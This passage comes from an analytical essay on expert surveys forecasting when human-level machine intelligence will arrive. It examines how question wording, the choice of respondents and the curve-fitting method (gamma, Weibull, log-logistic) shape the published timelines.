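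The fixed-probabilities format also makes it awkward to say that HLMI may never come, because respondents have to type "never" into a box that asks for a number of years. Hardly anyone did. In the fixed-years format, a doubter can enter low probabilities. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for the 90% point of HLMI is about 457,000 years, which four such answers among 875 respondents would produce. Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012–13 offered "never" as a tick-box option, and 28 of 170 people chose it for the 90% question. The two polls differ in population and definition, but the gap between 16% and 0.5% is large, so some ESPAI respondents probably doubted that HLMI would ever become 90% likely and entered a year anyway.

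Misreading may push the fixed-years answers the other way. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving in the first ten years, a 20% chance in the next ten, and a 20% chance in the following twenty. The correct answers are 10%, 30% and 50%, because the question asks about the chance *by* each year. A respondent who thinks it asks about each period separately will enter 10%, 20% and 20%, and the forecast will look much later than they believe. Some respondents do make this mistake. Grace and colleagues threw out answers from 206 participants whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for a running total. But their check would not catch answers like 10%, 20% and 20%, which never fall, and nobody knows how many of these remain.

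Anchoring can have much larger effects than these, at least on small probabilities. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction. Those who answered in percent gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

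AI Impacts doubts that this result applies much to its own respondents. As far as it knows, only one study has found the effect, and someone whose real estimate is one in a million would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Even if the effect is real, it does not show which answer is better. For timelines, it matters mainly for very low answers such as the 0% for FAOL within ten years, which could mean anything from "impossible" to "one in five hundred".

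### Which date readers hear about

Most people who come across the survey see only one of its dates. Adamczewski looked at the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven of them gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Seven articles are too few for a reliable percentage, but it is clear enough that the HLMI date is cited more often.

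Press headlines also favour the earlier date. PYMNTS's headline is *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. VentureBeat's article covers both questions, but its headline, *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, mentions only the one about tasks.

It is reasonable to prefer the HLMI date, 2047, because more than twice as many people answered that question and the date is closer to other judgment-based forecasts. But a reader who was 30 in 2023 would be 54 in 2047 and 123 in 2116, so leaving out the later date changes whether they should expect to live to see machine intelligence. Adamczewski prefers to merge the two results into a single forecast, arguing that publishing both makes it easier for people to pick the one that fits what they already think.

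The difference between the two question formats is even less visible, because Grace and colleagues combine them in all the forecasts they display. Someone who reads "2047" can't tell that one half of the sample pointed to 2040 and the other to 2057.

### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

In 2025, LEAP's organisers gave their panelists three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, but more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

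Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected to both the question and how the institute reported the answers. Bouchard thought the slow scenario already included a great deal of progress. Panelists could not choose anything slower, which might have anchored them on fast progress.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so a panelist who expected almost no progress could still choose the slow one. He added that other LEAP questions cover the full range of outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, pointed out that panelists gave the slow scenario only 28%, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had thought it wildly ambitious. Bouchard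 answered that one can't detect a wording effect from a single version of a question, whatever the answers. That seems right to me, and it is why ESPAI's method of randomly assigning respondents to different wordings is so useful. Murphy said that LEAP was also running wording experiments.

The more serious objection was that the 23% was a predicted share of votes, not a probability. The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario when they look back at the end of 2030. Bouchard compared it to an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but not 55%.

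The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. An example with similar figures goes like this. An expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose it anyway. The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

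This is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises squared error. An expert who considered only the most likely outcome would write 20%.

The same calculation works in reverse. If an expert with these views about the panel answers 23%, they must think rapid progress is only about 4% likely, because (23 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 0.04. If they expect 10% of panelists to be wrong whether or not progress is rapid, the implied probability is 16%. It is 23% only if they expect the whole panel to be right. The published number is therefore compatible with quite different beliefs about AI.

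The institute asked about the panel's votes because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a question about votes will have a definite answer that the organisers can score. Ezra Karger of the institute added that an expert who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict what their colleagues will say. titotal accepted the need for questions that can be scored, but doubted that one question can separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panelists will choose at random. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report as a whole, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings.

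By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't make the answers reliable, because nobody knows how many panelists understood the question. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had mistaken the vote share for the chance that a scenario would come first. The original report had made similar mistakes, describing the question differently in the main text and a footnote.

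titotal suggested asking panelists directly how likely each scenario is, and then asking separately what the panel will say. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI goes part of the way. The answer really is a probability, but it still depends on what the respondent thinks of the panel.

### Unstable opinions or partial measurements

Adamczewski writes that a purist might take effects like these to show that expert opinion about the date is "undefined or unstable", with researchers forming a forecast only when they read the question. Another view is that each wording measures part of what researchers believe, so it makes sense to combine the answers. Adamczewski prefers to combine them and keep the separate results available. He points out that Grace and colleagues already merge the two question formats, so anyone who objects to merging on principle would have to report four forecasts, one for HLMI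 and one for FAOL in each format.

The wording effects are large enough to cast doubt on the average forecasts. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if a seemingly unimportant change in wording moves the answer a long way, even the average answer to any one question may be a poor guide to the truth. A larger sample would not help, because averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, while a question's wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. Combining two wordings helps only if they shift answers in opposite directions.

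However, the answers do seem to respond to events. Both the HLMI date and the FAOL date moved much closer after the launch of ChatGPT. In 2023, even the question format that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast from 2022. It would be odd for both dates to move like this if researchers were making up their answers on the spot. The earlier record is less consistent, though, since the FAOL date moved much later between 2016 and 2022 while the HLMI date barely changed.

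A more direct test would be to ask the same people both questions and show them any conflict between their answers. ESPAI asks each respondent when machines will be able to do either every task (HLMI) or every job (FAOL), so nobody has to explain why the second would take another seventy years. If most respondents changed one answer, the organisers would learn which date they trust more, and if most kept both, respondents could explain what they think a job involves besides its tasks.

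## Why researchers expect a long wait, and which researchers expect it

LEAP's panelists explain their forecasts in writing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Other researchers have given their reasons in interviews or in a survey by their professional association. Their arguments need to be considered separately from theories about why researchers lean towards late dates, such as caution after past failures, because an overcautious researcher may still have a good argument.

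### Arguments for a long wait

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means building larger models and training them on more data with more computing power. According to Teun van der Weij, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. Respondents could choose which of the report's themes to answer questions on, and only 31% chose embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

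The question was also about a method rather than a date, so someone who thinks AGI needs one more good idea could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years. The result is evidence for a long wait only if new ideas take a long time to find.

The Decoder's account of the survey lists long-term planning, continuous learning and a basic understanding of the real world among the abilities that current systems lack. The strongest form of the argument is that more scale won't supply them. A model trained on a fixed body of text stops learning when training ends, however long the text is, while an employee keeps improving on the job. About 60% of respondents thought that at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and facts. TechSpot quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a contributor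 to the report, as objecting that the vast investment in scaling came without a comparable effort to understand the systems.

Later results count against the general doubt about progress more than against the specific complaint about learning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that divides human cognition into ten domains. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but long-term memory was still a critical weakness. The two models differ in training methods as well as scale, so scale alone may not explain the gain.

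Some researchers think the missing ability is having good ideas. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could take over AI research. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and they often expected the second to be harder for machines. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptional ideas in advance, so it is unclear what a model could learn this skill from.

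This is partly an argument about data, which five interviewees named as a possible limit. A scientist at a leading AI company said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". The limit is weakest where a computer can check the answer, because a model can then make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. In mathematics, for example, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The argument is much stronger for drug discovery, where testing a single idea can take months or years of laboratory work, as the same PhD student pointed out.

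Reliability is another worry, because small chances of error add up over a long job. A professor told Field and colleagues that a model would pass a key milestone if it could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. METR measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time the task takes a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success in May 2026. If a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour of work, the model would succeed on 56% of eight-hour tasks and 6% of forty-hour tasks, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about eight minutes.

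However, the previous record, set in April, was 1.5 hours, so by the same calculation one new model halved the rate of fatal mistakes. A model that corrects its own errors would also do better on long tasks than this calculation suggests.

Physical work is another reason researchers expect delay. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI, or AI that acts in the physical world, argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge people take for granted. A system also has to learn how to act by trying things, in simulation or with a real robot, because watching video isn't enough. Yet the chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level abilities, and people who know the difficulties well do not add many years for them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the report on the first ESPAI, cites a survey by Toby Walsh in which the median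 date was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among other AI experts. In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, one respondent said their date would be only one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer jobs.

Finally, progress may slow because growth in computing power slows. Researchers raised this possibility in 11 of the 25 interviews, some seeing it as an engineering problem and others as a physical barrier. Funding could also run out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists attribute high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expect AI agents to raise companies' revenue without extra staff.

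Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in LEAP expected annual private investment in AI to reach $260 billion by 2030, twice the 2024 figure. That is only about 12% growth a year, though the figures may leave out much of what publicly traded companies spend. Anyone who expects investment to grow this slowly has good reason to expect slower progress too.

### Theories about researchers' judgment

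Researchers know the unsolved problems in their own area best, which may make human-level AI look further away to them. In the 2016 ESPAI, respondents with a first degree from North America gave a median of 41 years for automating surgeons and 124 years for automating AI researchers. Respondents from Asia and Europe also put their own profession decades after surgery. These answers fit that explanation, but AI research may simply be harder to automate.

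Other evidence counts against this theory. The 2023 respondents' estimates of progress in their own areas implied a slightly earlier date than the one they gave for HLMI. Hanson's veterans fit the theory better, since their estimates implied a wait of centuries. Perhaps the effect appears only after a long career, but that is conjecture.

Caution is a second possible cause. According to the AAAI report, AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after several "winters", periods of disappointment that followed over-promising. Before the rise of deep learning, many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Field and colleagues heard about a similar culture from academics. A professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better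 AI faster and faster, risked being thought "a bit of a crackpot".

These accounts are good evidence that the culture exists, but the idea that it changes survey answers is conjecture. ESPAI respondents answer confidentially, so they risk nothing by giving an early date, and most are too new to the field to remember an AI winter. They may have absorbed the habit from their supervisors, but nobody has tested this.

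A third theory is that people extend exponential trends in a straight line. In the ESPAI surveys, 67% of respondents in 2016 and 60% in 2023 said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it. But people can notice acceleration and still leave it out of their forecasts.

LEAP's eighth wave allows a test of the theory, though a rough one because it compares separate medians. When the survey opened in April 2026, METR's record for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave even odds of eight hours by 2030. If the growth they expected for 2026 continued at the same percentage rate, the record would pass eight hours in about September 2027. If it continued in a straight line, that would happen about a year later. The experts' 2030 is later than either date, so they seem to expect progress to slow.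 Straight-line thinking fits the superforecasters better, since their median was 2028. For HLMI, there is no agreed curve to extend, so the theory remains a guess.

The last theory is that researchers lack practice at forecasting, a weakness that Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody can have a track record on AGI. In 2016, a third of respondents said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when HLMI would arrive.

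Inexperience at forecasting could well explain why answers change so much with the wording, but not why they tend to fall late. LEAP's superforecasters have plenty of practice, yet their median date for AGI was only three years before the experts', and in the panel's first three waves they expected slightly less progress than the experts did. Superforecasters might share some bias with the experts, since they earned their records mainly on questions about the near future.

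### How much the respondents matter

The table shows each group's median or aggregate date for a 50% chance of machine intelligence. Surveys define it differently, so comparisons within a single survey are the fairest.

| Group | Asked in | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of AGI conferences | 2012 | Machines can do most professions | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2012 | Same | 2048 |
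| Greek AI association | 2013 | Same | 2050 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 2013 | Same | 2050 |
| ESPAI respondents with a first degree from Asia | 2016 | HLMI | 2046 |
| ESPAI respondents with a first degree from North America | 2016 | HLMI | 2090 |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Machines could do over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they do before 2100 | 2050 |

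The best-known result of Müller and Bostrom's poll, an overall median of 2040, matches the median for AGI attendees. That group supplied 72 of the 170 responses because 65% of its members replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. With fewer AGI attendees, the overall median would probably have been several years later.

Müller and Bostrom describe the AGI attendees as committed to the view that the field should return to pursuing general intelligence. The most-cited authors are older than the average academic and work mostly on technical AI. But the two groups' *mean* dates are almost the same, 2073 and 2072. The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching human level, while the median most-cited author gave 50%.

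Two older polls that Müller and Bostrom collected show a wider gap. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference attended by some veterans of the field's founding meeting in 1956, 100 of 123 respondents said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference gave a median date of 2045 for a 50% chance that machines could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The questions differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

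The largest gap within any of these surveys is between regions. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. Grace and colleagues also fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. It estimated that North Americans gave waiting times about 2.9 times as long as Asians did, and Europeans about 1.7 times as long. For comparison, asking for a year instead of a probability shortened the wait by about 29%.

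The regional gap varied by question, from less than half a year for truck drivers to about ten years for surgeons and 64 years for full automation of labor. It was widest for the events that are hardest to picture, so respondents' general attitudes towards technology may contribute to it, but the survey did not measure those attitudes.

A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't believe an intelligence explosion is possible. This seems to conflict with the early dates that Asian respondents gave, but Weibo users are not conference authors, and many of the Asian respondents in 2016 were studying or working outside Asia.

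### Predictions within one's own lifetime

Many people suspect that forecasters predict AI will arrive shortly before they expect to die, in time for them to benefit from it. If so, older researchers should give shorter waiting times than younger ones.

ESPAI's 2016 data do not show that more senior researchers expect a shorter wait. In the regression by Grace and colleagues, which measured seniority from the start of the PhD, researchers one standard deviation more senior gave a waiting time about 10% longer. This effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the data are compatible with anything from about 15% shorter to 42% longer. Citation counts did not predict the date either. This is not a strong test of the effect of age, because the average respondent had started a PhD less than nine years before and the sample included few old researchers.

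The forecast dates are better evidence against the claim. In 2016, the North American group's forecast put HLMI 74 years away, when a 30-year-old would be 104, and full automation of labor was forecast to be 122 years away. The most-cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom were older than most academics, yet their median forecast was ten years later than that of the AGI attendees.

A related claim is that forecasters always put AGI 15 to 25 years away. Sarma and colleagues mention this pattern but note that it comes from a limited set of predictions. Of the three ESPAI forecasts for HLMI, only the 2023 forecast falls in that range.

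### Company researchers and academics

Field and colleagues found that academics and researchers at frontier labs, which they count as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, disagreed about how hard it will be to automate AI research. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new concepts. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

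The interviews are useful for their arguments, but 25 people are too few to show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and ten of the participants came through personal networks and recommendations. A language model sorted the transcripts into categories such as "clear path". The interviews were also about automating AI research, and someone who expects that soon could still expect machines to take much longer to do every human job.

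Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists on the LEAP panel. This doesn't necessarily contradict the interviews. The industry group includes technical staff at leading AI companies, but the group's average could hide a minority who expect much earlier dates. The heads of those companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, dates that most panelists reject.

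AI safety leaders give dates closer to the companies' own. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about threats to humanity's survival, surveyed people who planned to attend. The 59 who let the organisers share their answers gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, and even the latest answer, 2045, was earlier than the LEAP experts' median that spring. The survey's definition of AGI included physical jobs, which should have made the dates later, but it also allowed for nearly a tenth of roles that machines still couldn't do.

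Selection is an obvious explanation for the early dates given by people who spend their careers preparing for AGI, because someone who thinks it is a century away has little reason to choose that work. But people outside this group give early dates too. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032.

### Inside knowledge or selection

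One explanation is that academics expect a longer wait because they see less of the evidence. Lab researchers can see models before the public does. Half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view on this expected that companies would keep a model for their own use if it could speed up AI research, which would increase the labs' advantage. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember how weak the systems were two and four years earlier, as well as the objections critics raised at the time, which "just turned out to be false".

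LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize problems shows that such evidence can be useful. In 2025, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore the statement or dismiss it as corporate talk. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about twenty months after the statement. Ignoring it was a mistake, although one success does not make company statements reliable in general.

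Selection could explain why researchers at the labs give earlier dates. Interviewees there said that "deep believers" often move to the labs from academia, so the labs would have many people who expect machine intelligence early even if nobody learned anything after joining. Sceptical interviewees added that companies have to please investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Colleagues may also reinforce each other's views, since lab leaders encourage discussion of self-improving AI. In academia, one lab researcher said, people fear losing funding if they bring it up.

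People who have left the labs offer a partial test of whether inside knowledge leads everyone to the same conclusion, because they have had that knowledge and no longer work there. The four in the study held mixed views about how clear the path is, which is some evidence that it doesn't. But four is a very small sample, their knowledge may be out of date, and some may have left because they had doubts.

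Selection and knowledge can also combine. People who expected fast progress joined the labs, and the progress they then saw may have justified their expectations. But neither is enough to produce agreement, as Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

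## Turning one person's answers into a probability curve

ESPAI records each researcher's forecast as only three points, which the organisers turn into a full probability curve before calculating a headline date.

### Why three points are not enough

Adamczewski points out that the raw numbers may be better for someone who wants the answers to one question in one format, because they contain no assumptions except the respondents' own. But the raw numbers cover only the years or probabilities named in the question. For example, a researcher who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20 years has given no figure for year 10.

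Answers to fixed-years questions are also hard to compare across surveys, because the years are counted from the date of each survey. "Within ten years" meant by 2026 to respondents in 2016 and by 2033 to respondents in 2023. To find out whether researchers have changed their minds about 2033, an analyst needs a 2033 figure from the 2016 respondents, but they were never asked for one.

The two question formats are even harder to merge, because an average of "20 years" and "30%" means nothing. Once everyone has a curve, an analyst can read all the curves at the same year, whichever format produced them. Curves also allow comparison between the HLMI question, which asks about 40 years ahead, and the FAOL question, which asks about 50.

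The drawback is that the curve includes probabilities the respondent never gave. ESPAI's respondents type numbers into boxes and never see the curve, so they can't object to it.

### Fitting a gamma curve

Grace and colleagues first clean the answers. If someone typed "2033" into a box meant for a number of years, they subtract 2023 and record 10, and they change "<20" to 20. They then use a computer to find the curve in one family, the gamma distributions, that comes closest to the person's three points.

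A gamma distribution has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability per year at time t is

f(t) = t^(k − 1) × exp(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

Γ(k) depends only on the shape, k, and makes the total probability 100%. The chance of arrival by year t is the area under f up to t, which can be found with a computer or a statistical table. The mean is k × θ.

Doubling the scale θ doubles the time to every percentile. The shape determines how the hazard rate changes over time. A shape of 1 gives the constant rate described earlier, and a larger shape gives a rate that starts at zero and rises. A whole-number shape can be read as the number of breakthroughs that must come one after another. For example, a shape of 3 and a scale of 10 years describe the wait for three such breakthroughs, if each takes ten years on average and is equally likely to come at any moment. That description suits machine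 intelligence fairly well, but Adamczewski notes that the earlier ESPAI analyses give no reason for choosing the gamma.

Suppose one person gave the median HLMI answers from 2023: 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years nearly matches them, reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. The curve also gives this person's probabilities for other periods, such as a 24% chance of HLMI within ten years.

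The close match at 90% is partly luck, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can be made to match two answers exactly but matches a third only by coincidence. The scale stretches everything equally, so the ratio between two percentiles depends only on the shape. In this example the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date, and only a shape of about 1.52 produces that ratio. Once the shape and scale are set to match those two answers, the 90% point falls a little over 52 years away, whether the respondent said 50, 80 or 200.

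The median FAOL answers of 40, 70 and 100 years are harder to fit because they are evenly spaced, while every gamma curve is skewed to the right. A larger shape reduces the skew but also makes the curve narrower relative to its median, so any gamma wide enough for these answers has a noticeable right tail. The closest fit by the measure that Grace and colleagues use has a shape of about 8.6 and a scale of 8.3 years, and gives roughly 43, 69 and 104 years. A gamma with a shape of 7 and a scale of 10.5 years would almost match the first two answers, at 41 and 70 years, but would put the third at 111.

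### How to measure a miss

"Closest" needs a definition. Write p for the probability that the respondent attached to a year and c for the probability that the curve gives for the same year. Grace and colleagues minimise the squared error, summed over the three points:

squared error = Σ (p − c)²

For the HLMI example, the gamma distribution with a shape of 1.5 gives probabilities of 10.2%, 50.0% and 88.4% at years 5, 20 and 50, with a squared error of about 0.00025. A shape of 1.6 and a scale of 15.6 years give 9.3%, 50.0% and 89.3%, which lowers the error to about 0.00009. The computer keeps adjusting the shape and scale until no further change lowers the error.

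*A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes minimising the squared error in cumulative probabilities as the largely standard approach for expert judgments. Adamczewski thinks it is the wrong approach here because it treats a miss of five percentage points near 50% the same as one near 99%.

In one of his examples, a respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted gamma made it 99.98% likely. Measured by squared error, this is an ordinary ten-point miss. But the curve cut the chance that the event would take longer than 150 years from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

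Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

log loss = −Σ [p × ln(c) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − c)]

Like the squared error, the log loss is lowest when c equals p at every point. But ln(1 − c) approaches minus infinity as c nears 100%, so the penalty for false certainty grows without limit. Moving a stated 90% to 99.98% adds about 26 times as much log loss as moving a stated 50% to 59.98%, although the squared error is the same in both cases.

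He found that when a gamma curve could not get near all three points, the squared-error method tended to fit two of them well and one badly. The badly fitted point was always the 10% or the 90% point. By his informal estimate, this led to extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents. Most of the other curves were close to those that log loss would have produced.

Small misses matter much less, because the answers are rough. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) notes that analysts often expect experts to judge probabilities only to the nearest 0.05 or so. The FAOL fit is acceptable by that standard, since the gamma gives about 8%, 52% and 88% at years 40, 70 and 100, all within two and a half percentage points of the stated answers. The fit looks worse in years than in probabilities because the curve is fairly flat near its ends, where a small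 change in probability moves the date a long way. Rounding cannot, however, explain a gap as large as the one between 90% and 99.98%.

### Other families of curves

The Weibull distribution also has a shape and a scale, here k and λ, but its cumulative curve has a simple formula:

P(by t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k)

It is almost symmetrical when its shape parameter is about 3.5, so it suits the FAOL answers much better than the gamma does. The table shows the years when three families reach 10%, 50% and 90% for the two sets of median answers.

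| Curve | Answers of 5, 20 and 50 years | Answers of 40, 70 and 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 4.9, 20, 53 | 43, 69, 104 |
| Weibull | 4.9, 20, 49 | 40, 70, 100 |
| Shifted log-logistic | 5, 20, 50 | 40, 70, 100 |

The Weibull's exact match in the last column is a coincidence, since it too has only two parameters. The generalised gamma adds a third by raising a gamma-distributed time to a power, and it includes both the gamma and the Weibull as special cases. But Adamczewski found by extensive trial that it still can't pass through every set of three points, and he says he knows of no three-parameter family that can.

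For the fixed-probabilities format, at least, such curves do exist. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses the shifted log-logistic distribution, which reaches probability p at time

t(p) = μ + (σ/γ) × [(p/(1 − p))^γ − 1]

The median is μ. The odds p/(1 − p) at 10%, 50% and 90% are 1/9, 1 and 9, so 9^γ equals the gap between the 50% and 90% dates divided by the gap between the 10% and 50% dates. For the HLMI answers that ratio is 30/15 = 2, which makes γ about 0.32 and σ about 9.5 years. When the two gaps are equal, γ is zero and the formula becomes a symmetrical logistic curve. The formula can fit any 10%, 50% and 90% dates that are in increasing order.

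The drawback is that, with the HLMI answers, the curve starts ten years before the survey and puts 3% of the probability on dates that have already passed. *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* describes a family of curves that avoids this. The analyst chooses the earliest possible date, and the curve then passes exactly through any 10%, 50% and 90% answers. But the percentiles must be evenly spaced around the median, so this family does not help with fixed-years answers such as 10%, 30% and 50%.

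Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, had to fit curves to answers in both formats. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. They had planned to use gamma curves, but a gamma curve has only two parameters and could not reproduce three answers. They tried four more flexible families in turn and kept the first that came within a year of every answer. For one of the families, the tolerance was one percentage point instead.

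The first family Dreksler and colleagues tried, the metalog, worked for 812 people (66%). None of the four families worked for 109 people (8.9%), who were left out of every result based on curves. No continuous curve can fit some answers, such as the same year for both 10% and 50%, which implies a sudden jump. A gamma fit would distort such an answer but keep the person in the sample, and it isn't obvious that leaving people out is better. Flexibility has another drawback. One of the four families blends three skewed bell curves and has twelve parameters, so many versions of it pass through the same three points but differ in between.

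Adamczewski's own solution is to interpolate, drawing a smooth curve through all of a respondent's points, however many there are, with an upper or lower limit if needed. The mathematics is proprietary and is part of a tool he developed, but he has published the fitted curves so that others can check the results.

The choice of curve and loss function hardly affects the survey's combined forecast. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curve with interpolated curves, Weibull curves and generalised gammas, and switched between squared error and log loss. None of these changes had a dramatic effect. He is confident that curves that match the answers are an improvement, but he considers their numerical impact minimal and says he does not fully understand why it is so small.

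Badly fitted curves may have little effect on the average. For example, if 15% of the curves were off by ten percentage points in some year, all in the same direction, the average probability for that year would move by only 1.5 points. Bad fits matter more to anyone studying individual respondents, such as the most sceptical ones.

### Beyond the last answer

An exact fit at three points is little evidence that the curve is right for the years after the last one. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* illustrates the general problem with an expert who gives a median and two quartiles. Infinitely many distributions fit those answers, and their tails can differ widely.

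For machine intelligence, the problem is worst in the fixed-years answers about FAOL, where the median probabilities were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. We can imagine that one person gave all three answers. The lognormal distribution in the table is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years.

| Curve | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | Reaches 50% after | Reaches 90% after |
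|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6%, 2%, 10% | 142 years | 277 years |
| Gamma | 0.5%, 2%, 10% | 158 years | 366 years |
| Lognormal | 0.4%, 2%, 10% | 229 years | about 1,050 years |

A respondent who rounds to whole percentages could not tell these curves apart over the first fifty years, but their medians differ by almost ninety years and their 90% points by more than seven centuries. In an earlier calculation, holding the last hazard rate constant gave a median of 257 years from the same answers. The person said only that FAOL is unlikely within fifty years, so the probabilities after that come from the analyst's choice of curve.

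Even with more flexible curves, the analyst still has to choose the shape of the tail. The semi-bounded Johnson curves, which have an earliest date but no latest one, always have the same kind of tail as a lognormal. *The Generalized Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distribution System* adds a separate setting for the tail. The expert's three answers don't determine this setting, so an analyst can make very late dates more likely while the curve still passes through all three.

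Asking for more points on the curve would help. Someone who gives FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years could also say how likely it is within 100 and 200 years. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format does collect later dates by asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90%, but that question assumes the chance will eventually get that high.

### Answers of "never"

All the curves described so far eventually reach 100%. An analyst who fits one to a sceptic's answers therefore assumes that machine intelligence is certain to arrive, even if the sceptic thinks it probably won't.

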